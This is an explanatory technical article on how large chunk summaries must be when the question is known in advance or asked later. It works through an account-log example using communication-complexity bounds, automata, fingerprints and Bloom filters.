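# Query-aware and query-oblivious summaries in chunk-by-chunk reading

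## What does it mean for a summary to know the question?

Chunk-by-chunk reading is a way of answering questions about a text that is too long for one reader. Each reader gets one piece of the text, called a chunk, and writes a short chunk summary without seeing the other chunks. Another reader, the combiner, answers the question from those summaries alone. The readers can be people or language models, which are programs that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the combiner never sees the text itself, its answer depends a good deal on what the summary writers tried to keep. A writer who knows the question can keep what is relevant to it, which is easier than preparing for any question someone might ask later.

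If a long text produces more chunk summaries than one combiner can read, the procedure repeats. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summarisation, describes the usual recipe. A language model summarises every chunk, merges as many neighbouring summaries as fit into its input, and repeats the merging until one summary is left, forming a tree. The study also describes a sequential method, in which the model carries one summary through the text and revises it after every chunk. The model then has some idea of chunks 1 to 39 when it reads chunk 40, but work on chunk 40 can't start until chunk 39 is finished. Merging steps in the *BooookScore* tree can also use some earlier context, because each can see the preceding summary at its own level.

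The most common reason for reading in chunks is that a language model has a context window, a hard limit on how much text it can take in at once. In November 2026 the news site EconoTimes reported that one cloud provider's catalogue listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with a one-million-token window. A large company's email archive is much longer than that. People also used to divide texts because models processed long inputs unreliably, but that reason has weakened. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieval from inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens.

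Time limits human readers much more than context length does. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a tree of summaries so that people could judge the summary of a book they had not read. In an experiment, the research organisation Ought (2020) showed each participant only one step of an argument about a text. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the general idea as breaking a task into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Independence also saves time, since 64 readers can each take one chunk and work in parallel, finishing in about the time one chunk takes.

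### A log of accounts

Take a log in 64 chunks. Each chunk lists 1,000 different account identifiers out of 2^40 possible ones, which is about 1.1 trillion. Writing down one identifier takes 40 bits, so a chunk copied out in full takes 40,000 bits and the whole log 2.56 million. An auditor has two questions for it:

- Does account X appear?
- What share of entries have property P?

Here P is any yes-or-no test that a reader can apply to an identifier, such as whether it belongs to the block of numbers issued to one bank branch.

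The two questions about the list place very different demands on a summary. The question about account X depends on a single entry and needs an exact answer. The answer to the question about P is a number, and the auditor will usually accept a close estimate. *Space Lower Bounds for Itemset Frequency Sketches* (Liberty, Mitzenmacher and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar distinction for databases, between an "indicator", which returns one bit for whether a pattern is frequent, and an "estimator", which returns the frequency to within a stated error. An account that appears once in the log makes up one of 64,000 entries, or 0.0016%, so an estimate of shares that is accurate to within a percentage point cannot distinguish that account from one that never appears.

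The budget is the largest size that a summary may have, in bits or in tokens. If a model has a vocabulary of 2^17 (131,072) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. A budget of 100 tokens is then at most 1,700 bits, which is about 4% of a chunk, or enough to copy 42 of its thousand identifiers. In a tree where every summary has the same budget, summaries at higher levels have fewer bits per entry. If a combiner can read eight summaries at a time, the 64 chunk summaries become eight, and the eight become one, which has 1,700 bits to represent 64,000 entries.

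### Question first or summary first

A summary is query-aware if its writer had seen the question before writing it, and query-oblivious if the summary came first. Many papers call the second kind "query-agnostic", and *Read As Human* (2026) calls the two kinds "task-aware" and "task-agnostic". In its survey of methods for shortening a model's input, *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) treats whether the compressor sees the question as the field's main division.

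The distinction also applies to a language model's KV cache, the stored keys and values through which the model attends to text it has already read. Engineers shrink this cache to save memory, and the shrunken cache does the same job as a summary. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, compare two protocols that differ only in whether the question is available before or after the compression method chooses and deletes parts of the cache.

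*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) formally models the second order of events. The paper is about AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly over a long task and must periodically shorten the record of what has happened. A "condenser" turns the record into a message no longer than the budget. Then a question arrives, and an "interpreter" must answer it from the message alone. The message cannot depend on the question, because the condenser runs before the question is asked. In chunk-by-chunk reading, the chunk reader is the condenser and the combiner is the interpreter.

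A system can receive the question without using it in its summary. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) discusses systems that compress a text into short numerical memories and receive the question along with the text. The paper argues that nothing in their training pushes them to tailor the memories to the question, and that the memories come out nearly the same whatever the question is. Such memories are query-aware in the sense that the question was available when they were made, but their contents are close to query-oblivious.

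A summary can also be query-aware for one question and query-oblivious for another. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a seven-sentence paragraph about Pushkin. The known question is whether Pushkin was a published author recognised by the Russian literary scene. A selector with room for two sentences keeps the first two, which answer it. Then somebody asks what was going on with Pushkin in 1820, but the evidence for that was in the fourth and sixth sentences, which the selector dropped. This is a later question, meaning one that the summary's writer did not know and that arrives after the summary is fixed. A summary tailored to an earlier question may be less useful for a later one than a summary tailored to no question.

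The same care is needed when summaries form a tree. If the chunk readers wrote before the question arrived and only the upper-level readers saw it, the upper summaries can be called query-aware, but they can draw only on what the chunk readers kept.

### How much a writer can know in advance

A summarizer may know something about the question without knowing it exactly. Database engineers likewise have to decide how much to assume about future queries whenever they prepare data ahead of time. *BlinkDB* (Agarwal, Mozafari and colleagues, 2013), which describes a system that answers database queries approximately from stored samples, distinguishes four possible assumptions. The strongest is that every future query is known. The next is that engineers know how often users will ask about particular values, such as how many queries will concern New York. A weaker assumption is that only the columns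 are predictable, so engineers know that users will go on filtering by city but not which city they will choose. The weakest is that queries are unpredictable. Stronger assumptions allow the stored data to be more efficient but make it less able to handle unexpected queries.

The same scale applies to the accounts log. At one end, the chunk readers know which account the auditor will ask about. Next, they have a probability distribution over questions, perhaps because the auditor works from a list of 500 suspicious accounts and checks some more often than others. Further along, they know only the question family, the set of questions that the summary may have to serve. In this case, the family is "does account X appear?" for any X. At the far end, they do not know even the family. The auditor may ask whether the identifiers in chunk 12 were in ascending order, which a summary designed for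 looking up accounts need not record.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) quantify this scale in *Sleep-time Compute*. A language model receives a text without its question, predicts what people are likely to ask, and rewrites the text to include useful inferences. They measure how predictable a question is by the log-probability that a separate language model assigns to it given the text. The log is a mixed case by this measure, because a writer might guess the form of the question with near certainty and still be missing 40 bits if every X is equally likely.

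In theoretical work, the condenser of a query-oblivious summary often knows more about the question than the word "oblivious" suggests. In the model that Tirmazi and colleagues use, both sides know the set of possible questions before the condenser starts. The definitions of Liberty and colleagues also fix the type of query in advance. Most of the mathematics of query-oblivious summaries, including the lower bounds on their size, therefore concerns a condenser that knows the set of possible questions but not which one will be asked.

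### Three standards for a good summary

A summary that must serve many questions can succeed in more than one sense. The auditor will tolerate a failure rate of δ, say 1%.

The weakest standard is that, when texts and questions come from a known distribution, the answer is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time. Nearly all experiments on language models report a figure of this kind, an accuracy over a set of test questions. How much that accuracy means depends on the distribution. If the auditor picked X uniformly from all 2^40 identifiers, a combiner with no summaries could answer "no" every time and be wrong only about once in 17 million questions, even though it would miss every account in the log. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that, in general, a method built for one distribution can do well on average but badly on a case that the distribution rarely produces.

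The other two standards hold for every text, however unusual. They assume that the writer makes some random choices, such as which entries to copy into a sample, and they differ in where the probability goes:

- For each: for every question q, Pr(the answer to q is right) ≥ 1 − δ.
- For all: Pr(the answers to every question q are right) ≥ 1 − δ.

*On Sketching Quadratic Forms* (2015), which studies small summaries of matrices and graphs, takes these names from compressive sensing, as Liberty and colleagues do. The change of word order makes a large difference. With δ at 1%, a "for each" summary of the log may give wrong answers to some 11 billion of the 1.1 trillion possible questions about X, provided that no particular X is likely to be among them, whereas a "for all" summary must, 99 times in 100, answer all 1.1 trillion correctly.

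Reusing a summary makes the "for each" standard weaker than it sounds, because the probability is over the writing of the summary, which happens only once. *BlinkDB*, in an earlier version of the database paper (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2012), points out that if a stored sample misrepresents the data for some query, the system will miss its error target every time a user repeats that query. Drawing a fresh sample for each query would restore the guarantee but is slow, so the system replaces its samples periodically in the background.

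"For each" also assumes that the asker chose the question without looking at the summary. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (Tirmazi et al., 2024), a paper on small summaries for counting distinct items, states this condition for random samples as a requirement that the queries not depend on the sample. It calls an asker who meets the condition an "oblivious adversary". In this term, unlike in "query-oblivious", it is the asker who has not seen the summary. Auditors often break the condition without malice. They use each answer to choose the next question, so after a few rounds the questions depend on chance features of the summary. A summary that is right for all questions at once doesn't have this weakness, because it gives no wrong answers. Tirmazi and colleagues leave the case of an asker who has seen the summary as an open problem.

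### Write once or write again

If the auditor names account X before the reading starts, each chunk reader can reply with yes or no. Those 64 replies are useless for account Y, so all 64 readers must reread their chunks. Readers can answer ten questions in one pass if they receive them together, but each new batch requires another pass. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost for an agent that has a history of 800,000 tokens and writes a new summary of 100,000 tokens for every question. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. A query-aware summary could be far shorter than 100,000 tokens, which would remove most of the writing time and most of the $5. The $8 for reading would remain, although providers may charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

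A query-oblivious summary allows one reading of a document to serve every later question. Luo and colleagues give the example of a contract that people ask dozens of questions about, where the summary saves rereading the contract each time. But somebody must decide what to keep before knowing what the questions will be. *Clarify, Then Focus* says that summaries a model writes page by page beforehand "fix in advance which details survive". If the summary lacks account Y, the combiner cannot recover it by reading the summary more carefully.

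## How small can a chunk summary be when the question is known?

The space a reader saves by knowing the question depends on the question, but for any fixed question the minimum summary size can be stated exactly. Two possible versions of a chunk, c and c′, are equivalent if swapping one for the other at the same place in the text never changes the answer, whatever the other chunks contain. If this relation divides all possible chunks into N equivalence classes, the smallest summary that never causes an error has log2(N) bits, rounded up.

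With fewer than N different summaries, two chunks from different classes would have to share one. Some set of other chunks makes the right answers for those two differ, but the combiner would receive the same messages in both cases and give the same answer, so it would be wrong in one of them. N summaries are enough. Each reader sends the number of its chunk's class, and for each number the combiner picks any chunk from that class, then works out the answer for the text made of the chunks it picked. This answer is right because replacing the real chunks with the picked ones, one at a time, never changes the answer.

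A summary cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the text it was computed from. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Class numbers are the shortest summaries that keep all of the text's information about that answer.

### Some small summaries

The classes are easy to count for many questions about the log of accounts. Suppose each of the 1,000 lines in a chunk also records a whole-dollar payment from $0 to $999.

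| Question about the whole log | What the summary records | Classes | Bits | How summaries combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does account X appear? | yes or no | 2 | 1 | OR |
| Is the number of entries with property P odd? | odd or even | 2 | 1 | exclusive OR |
| How many entries have property P? | a count from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 | addition |
| What is the largest payment? | the chunk's largest payment | 1,000 | 10 | keep the larger |
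| What is the mean payment among entries with property P? | their number and their sum | 500,000,501 | 29 | add the numbers, add the sums, then divide |
| Does the log match a pattern that a given 4-state automaton recognises? | where the automaton ends, for each state in which it might start | at most 256 | 8 | apply one map after the other |

In the first row, chunks that list X form one class and all other chunks form the second. The combiner answers yes if any of the 64 summaries is a yes. If the summaries are combined in a tree, a yes-or-no summary stays at one bit at every level. A count needs slightly more bits at higher levels, reaching 16 bits for the whole log, which can hold from 0 to 64,000 entries with property P.

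When the question asks for a mean, the readers must send something other than the means of their own chunks. If one chunk has a single relevant payment of $900 and another has 999 of them averaging $100, the mean of the two chunk means is $500, but the true mean is $100.80. In *Data Cube*, Gray and colleagues call database operations such as counts, sums and maxima "distributive" because the database can compute each from the results for separate parts of the data. They call the mean "algebraic" because it can be computed from a fixed number of intermediate values for each part, here the sum and the count.

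The bit counts assume that readers make no mistakes. If each of 64 readers independently has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting that it found an account that is absent, the combiner raises a false alarm 47% of the time. If the question is whether a count is odd or even, the same error rate leaves the final answer right only 64% of the time. A reader who sends the line number where X appears, or "none", needs 10 bits instead of one, but someone can then check the report.

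Dividing the work can still help when a model has difficulty with the whole text. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, now two years old, whether strings of bits contained an even number of ones. Accuracy was higher when each copy of the model found the parity of one part of the string and the results were combined in a tree than when every copy read the whole string and the copies voted. The advantage grew with the length of the string.

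### A pattern that crosses a chunk boundary

Suppose the auditor asks whether any three consecutive entries in the log have property P. If chunk 12 ends with two such entries and chunk 13 begins with one, the answer is yes. But if each reader checks only its own chunk for a run of three, every reader could truthfully report finding none.

An automaton can deal with this. It is a machine that reads a text one entry at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states, of which four are enough here. States 0, 1 and 2 record how many entries with property P the machine has just read in a row. It moves to state 3 when the run reaches three, and stays there. The reader of chunk 13 does not know which state the machine will be in at the start of the chunk, so the reader works through the chunk from each of the four states and records the final state each time. The resulting transition map holds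 four 2-bit values, or 8 bits in all.

In the example, let chunk 12 begin with an entry that lacks property P, and let chunk 13 begin with a single P entry and end with an entry that lacks P. Neither chunk contains three P entries in a row.

| State on entry | After chunk 12 alone | After chunk 13 alone | After chunk 12, then chunk 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
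| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Chunk 12 takes state 0 to state 2, and chunk 13 takes state 2 to state 3, so the combiner finds the run. The combined map for the two chunks is also 8 bits long. The combiner can group neighbouring maps in any way as long as they stay in order, so the method works in a tree of any shape.

Nidhögg (2026), in *Certified Split Points for Parallel Lexing*, traces the idea to Hillis and Steele, who treated every character of a text as a function from states to states. Their example was splitting program code into its basic symbols, where a chunk can begin in the middle of a quotation or a comment. With this method, processing a chunk from four possible starting states takes four times as long as from one. *A Speculative Parallel DFA Membership Test* (2012) balances the load by making the first chunk four times as long as each of the others, because its starting state is known.

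### One-sided and two-sided equivalence

The first chunk is a simpler case in another way too. Other text can follow it but not precede it, so fewer differences matter. Automata theory has a separate notion of equivalence for each situation. Let L be the set of texts for which the answer is yes. Brzozowski, Szykuła and Ye (2015), in *Syntactic complexity of regular ideals*, give the definitions:

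- Nerode equivalence: for every continuation v, xv is in L exactly when yv is.
- Myhill equivalence: for every u and v, uxv is in L exactly when uyv is.

Nerode equivalence is the right criterion for the first chunk, and also for the running summary that a sequential reader carries through a text. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the number of its classes is finite exactly when some finite automaton recognises L, and it equals the number of states in the smallest such automaton. For a chunk in the middle of the text the criterion is Myhill equivalence. Its classes form a structure called the syntactic monoid, in which multiplying two classes means putting a text from one before a text from the other. These classes correspond one to one to the transition maps of the smallest automaton. (Fixing the length of the chunks can only reduce the number of classes.)

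Reading chunks independently can therefore take more bits. With an n-state automaton, a sequential reader needs log2(n) bits, while an independent chunk summary has to identify one of up to n^n transition maps, which takes up to n·log2(n) bits. Often there are far fewer maps. Brzozowski and colleagues show three three-state automata with 3, 9 and 27 maps. The running summary takes 2 bits for each automaton, while an independent chunk summary takes 2, 4 and 5 bits respectively.

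The question about three entries in a row needs only 4 of its 8 bits. All chunks that contain a run of three form one class. Any other chunk affects the answer only through the number of P entries at its start and at its end, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. This adds nine classes, for a total of ten. Brzozowski and colleagues prove a general limit for questions of the form "does this pattern occur somewhere?". If the smallest automaton has four states, there are at most 25 classes, so 5 bits are always enough.

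Summaries are usually small for real patterns too. In *Simultaneous Finite Automata*, Sin'ya, Matsuzaki and Sassa (2014) built the maps for 20,312 patterns that a network security program searches for. In 98.6% of cases the number of maps was at most the square of the number of states, so reading chunks independently at most doubled the bits, apart from rounding. For six patterns, the number of maps exceeded the cube of the number of states. These patterns looked for a long series of letters in order with anything in between. One of them had 10 states and 3,739 maps, which still takes only 12 bits, against 4 for a sequential reader.

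Some patterns have no finite automaton. Nidhögg gives the example of Lua, a programming language in which a long quotation opens with two square brackets that have any number of equals signs between them, and closes only at two closing brackets with the same number. A chunk may therefore begin inside any of infinitely many kinds of quotation. Even though the question is always which parts of the program are quotations, no summary of fixed size can cover them all.

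### Known questions that need long summaries

Sometimes the summary has to be long because the answer is long. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a single query, "Which of n items are present?" Each of the 2^n subsets is a different answer, so the summary needs n bits.

A question with a short answer can also need a long summary. The median payment in the log is a single number below 1,000, but any payment in this chunk could be that median, depending on how many smaller and larger payments the other chunks contain. The summary must therefore record how often each amount occurs in the chunk. Counting the possible summaries shows that this takes 1,994 bits, compared with 10 for the maximum. *Data Cube* puts the median and the most frequent value in a third group, "holistic" operations, for which no fixed number of intermediate values is enough.

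Suppose the auditor asks whether any account appears in two different chunks. The answer is one bit, and all 64 readers know the question before they start. This is set disjointness, the standard hard problem of communication complexity, which studies how many bits separated parties must exchange to compute something together. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives a short proof that if there are n possible accounts and the answer must always be right, a summary needs at least n bits. A chunk can list any subset of the accounts, so there are 2^n possible chunks. There are only 2^(n−1) possible summaries of n − 1 bits, so two different chunks must share one. Some account is in one of these chunks and not in the other. If another chunk lists only that account, the right answer is yes in one case and no in the other, but the combiner cannot tell the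 cases apart.

The same reasoning applies to the log, where each chunk has exactly 1,000 of the 2^40 identifiers. No two sets of identifiers are equivalent, so the summary must distinguish all the possible sets, which takes 31,471 bits. Copying out the chunk takes 40,000 bits, and the summary is smaller only because it leaves out the order of the entries. At 17 bits per token, the summary would be 1,852 tokens long, whereas one bit was enough to answer "does account X appear?"

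Roughgarden also proves a bound that allows for errors. If one party sends a single message and the other must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input, the message needs a number of bits proportional to n. The bound also holds for chunk summaries, because a combiner with only a summary of the second chunk has less information than one with the whole chunk. *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024) states a stronger version, in which an error rate of 1/2 − ε requires at least a constant times εn bits even if the parties can reply to each other as often as they like. Asking the readers follow-up questions therefore doesn't avoid the bound.

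Answering several ordinary-looking questions would also show whether any account repeats. The number of different accounts in the log is 64,000 only if none repeats, so a summary that gives the exact number would be enough to tell. An estimate of how often the most frequent account appears, even to within 20%, would also be enough, because it would distinguish once from twice. Roughgarden uses this to show that such an estimate needs a long summary too.

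Estimating the number of different accounts takes a much smaller summary than counting them exactly. All readers share a random function that assigns each identifier a number between 0 and 1, and each reader sends the smallest number in its chunk. The combiner keeps the smallest of these. Repeated accounts have no effect, since the same identifier always gets the same number. With k different accounts, the smallest number is on average 1/(k + 1), so its inverse is a rough estimate of k, and repeating the procedure with other random functions refines the estimate. Accepting an approximate answer saves almost no space when the question is which account appears most often.

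### Comparing whole chunks

Without randomness, checking whether two chunks are identical takes just as large a summary. Each possible first chunk needs its own summary, because the second chunk might be an exact copy of it. If the method can use randomness and accept a small risk of error, the summary can be much smaller.

To check whether their chunks are identical, both readers use the same random string of bits, as long as a chunk. Each reader counts the ones in its chunk at the positions where the random string has a one, then sends a single bit for whether the count is odd. Identical chunks always give the same bit. If the chunks differ, the bits agree with probability exactly 1/2, because the random string is equally likely to include or leave out each position where they differ. With k independent random strings, each reader sends k bits, called a fingerprint, and different chunks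 pass as identical with probability 2^−k. With 30 bits, this probability is less than one in a billion, however long the chunks are.

The length a fingerprint needs depends heavily on whether the parties share a random string, or key. *Classical and quantum fingerprinting with shared randomness and one-sided error* describes two parties who each send a fingerprint to a referee who cannot see the originals, as in chunk-by-chunk reading, and notes that fingerprints of constant length are enough if the parties share a key. Without a shared key, fingerprints made of ordinary bits must be on the order of √n bits long for texts of n bits, according to *Quantum fingerprinting*. (*Quantum Fingerprints that Keep Secrets* (2010) credits this lower bound to Newman and Szegedy.) For a 40,000-bit chunk, that is roughly 200 bits, ignoring constant factors. Whoever distributes the chunks can easily distribute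 a key with them, but the text must be chosen without knowledge of the key.

*Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) lists how many bits two parties must exchange to solve equality and disjointness when they can message each other directly. For K-bit inputs, both problems require on the order of K bits without randomness. With randomness, equality requires only on the order of log K bits, but disjointness still requires on the order of K.

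Fingerprints also show why repeated accounts are much harder to find than repeated chunks. The 64 chunks form 2,016 pairs, and one 40-bit fingerprint per chunk is enough to compare them all with a false-alarm risk of about two in a billion. To find a repeated account, the combiner would need a fingerprint for every entry, and there are about two billion pairs of entries in different chunks. Keeping the false-alarm risk below 1% would then take 38 bits per entry, only two fewer than the identifiers have.

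### Questions that take several steps

In the median and disjointness examples, the other chunks determine which detail of a chunk matters. The same is true of questions with several steps, which are common. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the example "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" Suppose that chunk 5 names Mary as George's friend, and chunk 40 is a staff list that names Paula as Mary's boss. The reader of chunk 40 knows the question, but George is not on the list, and nothing in the chunk suggests that Mary matters more than anyone else. The reader needs the information in chunk 5 to know that it should look for Mary's boss.

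To be safe, the reader of chunk 40 would have to report everybody's boss. If the list covers 1,000 known people, each with one of 1,000 possible bosses, there are 1,000^1,000 possible lists, and each needs a different summary. The summary therefore needs 9,966 bits, although the answer takes only 10. A reader with less space might reasonably keep whatever resembles the question, such as any mention of George, and lose the line about Mary. That summary would be query-aware, but it would have no advantage over a query-oblivious one on the step that chunk 40 has to supply.

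A second round of reading allows much shorter summaries. Once chunk 5 has supplied Mary's name, the combiner can pass it to the reader of chunk 40 and get one name back. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that for a question with k such steps, a number of short messages proportional to k is enough, and that in the worst case no method can use fewer. Looking up a single known item takes only a constant number of messages. In their tests with 500 facts, repeated lookup generally did better than having several copies of the model read all the facts and vote, and its advantage grew with the number of steps. With only four steps, voting sometimes did better. They suggest that this is because each round can fail, which can outweigh the benefit of a shorter text when there are few steps.

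### When a few bits are enough

A query-aware summary can be small when the rest of the text can change what matters in the chunk in only a few ways. Suppose the answers to m local questions, all fixed before reading starts, determine the chunk's effect on the final result whatever the other chunks contain. If each answer takes at most b bits, a summary of m × b bits is enough. A count needs one local question with a 10-bit answer. The 4-state automaton needs four with 2-bit answers, one for each state in which it might arrive at the chunk. The staff list needs a thousand, even when the auditor's question is fully known. Leaving the auditor's question open adds more local questions, because a later question can then determine which detail matters, just as another chunk can.

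## How large must a summary be when any question may follow?

When the auditor may ask any question from a family, two versions of a chunk can share a summary only if they lead to the same answer for every question in the family, whatever the other chunks contain. *New lower bounds for CDS and f-routing* (Hasegawa and Mataraarachchi, 2026) states that, for a table with a row for each possible text and a column for each question, the number of bits in the shortest message that never causes an error is log2 of the number of distinct rows, rounded up.

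Overlaying the classes for each question in a family gives the classes for the whole family. There are at least as many of these as for the hardest single question, and at most the product of the class counts for all the questions. The minimum summary size in bits therefore lies between the largest single-question size and the sum of the single-question sizes. The sum is often too high because answers overlap. If the auditor may ask either how many entries have property P or whether that number is odd, the sum is 11 bits (10 for the count and 1 for its parity), but the count alone answers both questions.

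The table applies this to the question "does account X appear?" for chunks of 1,000 accounts.

| Accounts the auditor may ask about | Largest size for one question (bits) | Sum over all questions (bits) | Size the summary needs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, named in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of 500 suspicious accounts | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Any of a bank's one million accounts | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 11,400 |
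| Any of the 2^40 identifiers | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 31,471 |

Any combination of the 500 suspicious accounts can appear in a chunk, so the summary needs a full bit for each account. In the larger families, most combinations are impossible because a chunk has room for only 1,000 accounts. When the question can be about any of the 2^40 identifiers, the summary has to determine the chunk's whole set of accounts, which takes 31,471 bits, the same as in the search for repeated accounts.

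### Recovering any one bit

Allowing some wrong answers reduces these sizes, and the INDEX problem is the usual way to find out by how much. In INDEX, the chunk is a string of n random bits, and the later question is "what is bit i?", for a position i that the writer does not know. This is a simple case of one-way communication, where one party sends a single message and a second party, who alone knows the question, must answer it from that message. Without errors, the message needs n bits, because any two different strings have different answers to at least one question.

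Now suppose the combiner answers each question wrongly with probability at most δ. The bound uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with probability δ has entropy H(δ) = −δ log2 δ − (1 − δ) log2(1 − δ).

1. Before the summary arrives, the combiner's uncertainty about the chunk is n bits.
2. A summary of b bits removes at most b bits of uncertainty, so at least n − b remain.
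3. The combiner can guess any one bit with error at most δ. All it still has to learn about that bit is whether the guess is wrong, so by Fano's inequality the uncertainty about it is at most H(δ).
4. The uncertainty about the whole chunk is at most the sum over its bits, nH(δ).
5. Therefore n − b ≤ nH(δ), which gives b ≥ (1 − H(δ))n.

For n = 1,000 and an error rate of 10%, the summary needs at least 531 bits. At 1% it needs 919.

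Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove this bound in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* and show that a summary can come very close to it. Copying 800 of the 1,000 bits and guessing the other 200 gets about 90% of the answers right, since half the guesses will be right by luck. Their method needs far fewer bits. The writer and combiner agree beforehand on a list of strings, chosen so that every possible chunk matches at least one of them in at least about 90% of positions. The writer then sends only the number of the nearest string. Randomly shuffling and flipping the bits beforehand ensures that no position is wrong more often than the others.

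The difficulty comes entirely from the order of events. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* points out that if the combiner could send the first message, it would need about log2(n) bits to name the position. For 1,000 bits, the combiner would send a 10-bit question and receive a 1-bit reply.

Many families of questions contain INDEX as a special case. If some d questions can receive every combination of yes and no answers, they behave like d independent bits, and the same bound applies with d in place of n. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, call the largest such d the family's dual VC dimension. For the log, this dimension is 1,000, because a chunk can contain any subset of a given 1,000 accounts but can't fit 1,001. Hu and colleagues also prove that for texts from any known distribution, a summary whose size is proportional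 to d·log2(1/ε) can answer each question in the family with an error rate of at most ε.

*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) shows that compressing a language model's KV cache is at least as hard as solving INDEX. Attention returns a mixture of the cached values, weighted by how well their keys match the current query. Haris and Onak encode a table of bits in the values and choose keys that point in nearly perpendicular directions. A query that points strongly towards one key then returns almost exactly that key's value, which reveals the encoded bits. A compressed cache that still gave approximately the right attention output for every input would therefore solve INDEX, so its size must grow in proportion to the number of tokens, unless the keys and values have very few dimensions. They conclude that compression methods have to exploit the structure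 of actual data.

### Looking up any account

A summary for account look-ups can be much smaller if the combiner may sometimes answer yes for an absent account (a false positive). If it must never miss an account that is present, and may give false positives for at most a fraction ε of absent ones, the summary needs at least about N·log2(1/ε) bits for N accounts. With 1,000 accounts and ε at 1%, that is 6,644 bits, about a fifth of the size of an exact summary.

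*Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008) proves the bound by counting and credits it to Carter and colleagues. Each possible summary corresponds to the set of identifiers for which the combiner would answer yes. This set must contain all 1,000 accounts in the chunk, but it can cover only about 1% of the 2^40 identifiers. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen identifiers all fall inside a given 1% is 0.01^1,000. Covering every possible chunk therefore takes at least 100^1,000 different summaries, and distinguishing that many takes about 6,644 bits.

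A Bloom filter comes within a factor of 1.44 of this minimum. It is an array of bits that all start at zero. For each account, the writer uses several fixed hash functions to turn the identifier into seemingly random positions in the array, then sets the bits there to one. To look up an account, the combiner checks the bits at its positions and answers yes if all of them are one. The answer is always yes for an account in the chunk, and it is yes for an absent account only if other accounts happen to have set all of its positions. For 1,000 accounts and 1% false positives, the array needs about 9,600 bits and seven hash functions.

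With the 100-token budget from the start, which is 1,700 bits, even the best possible summary of this kind would give false positives for 31% of absent accounts. Copying out identifiers in the same space never produces a false positive, but it keeps only 42 accounts and misses the other 958.

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) work out the minimum summary size when both false positives and misses are allowed. If the combiner may miss 10% of the accounts that are present, the size at 1% false positives falls from 6,644 bits to about 5,500. With the same miss rate but no false positives, the summary would need about 28,000 bits. When space is short, accepting some false positives therefore saves far more bits than accepting some misses. Guo and Li offer this as one reason language models confidently assert false facts, since a model with limited memory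 for arbitrary facts does best by treating some falsehoods as true.

### Errors that add up

The false-positive rate for the whole log is much higher than the rate for one chunk. At 1% for each of 64 chunks, and with independent errors, the combiner raises a false alarm for 47% of absent accounts. The figure was the same for 64 error-prone readers of a known question, but here the false alarms occur even when every reader does its job correctly.

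To bring the false-positive rate for the whole log down to 1%, each chunk summary must have a rate of about 0.016%. That takes at least 12,637 bits per chunk, compared with 1 bit if the readers had known the account. The 64 summaries total about 809,000 bits. A single reader who read the whole log and wrote one summary at the end could achieve the same rate with about 425,000 bits, so working on the chunks separately nearly doubles the total.

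Errors also build up when one question involves many accounts. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a software agent that has recorded which outside packages a program uses and is then asked whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. If the list names T packages and each look-up has a false-positive rate of ε, the agent wrongly reports a match with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Similarly, an auditor who checks 500 absent accounts against one chunk summary with a 1% false-positive rate has a 99.3% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that risk at 1% for 500 accounts and all 64 chunks would take about 21,600 bits per chunk, more than half the size of a full copy.

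The problem is much worse in a tree with the same budget at every level, because the top summary has less than a thirtieth of a bit for each entry in the log. If that summary never misses an account in the log, it must wrongly report at least 98% of absent accounts as present.

### Selecting and rewriting

Tirmazi and colleagues show that bounds like these apply to any method of summarising, including a language model's. They treat the text as a set of items and summarising as a game with two versions. In the Context Selection Game, the summariser must keep some of the items unchanged. In the Context Generation Game, it may write any message that fits the budget. Both approaches are in use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a model write a summary of its history, while some other tools drop old messages.

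Their main theorem is that the smallest budget for the generation game equals the one-way communication complexity of the matching problem, meaning the length of the shortest message that allows answers at the same error rate. The proof is short because the condenser does the job of the sender and the interpreter that of the receiver. Any pair of procedures that works in one setting therefore works in the other, with the same message length and the same error on every text and question. If the procedures make random choices, this is true for each outcome of those choices, and so also on average.

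Because of this theorem, results about one-way messages apply directly to summaries. The lower bounds in this section count how many different messages the sender needs. They don't depend on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, so a more capable model can't get below them. Upper bounds are less dependable in practice because they show that a short enough summary exists, but a language model may be unable to write it or read it correctly.

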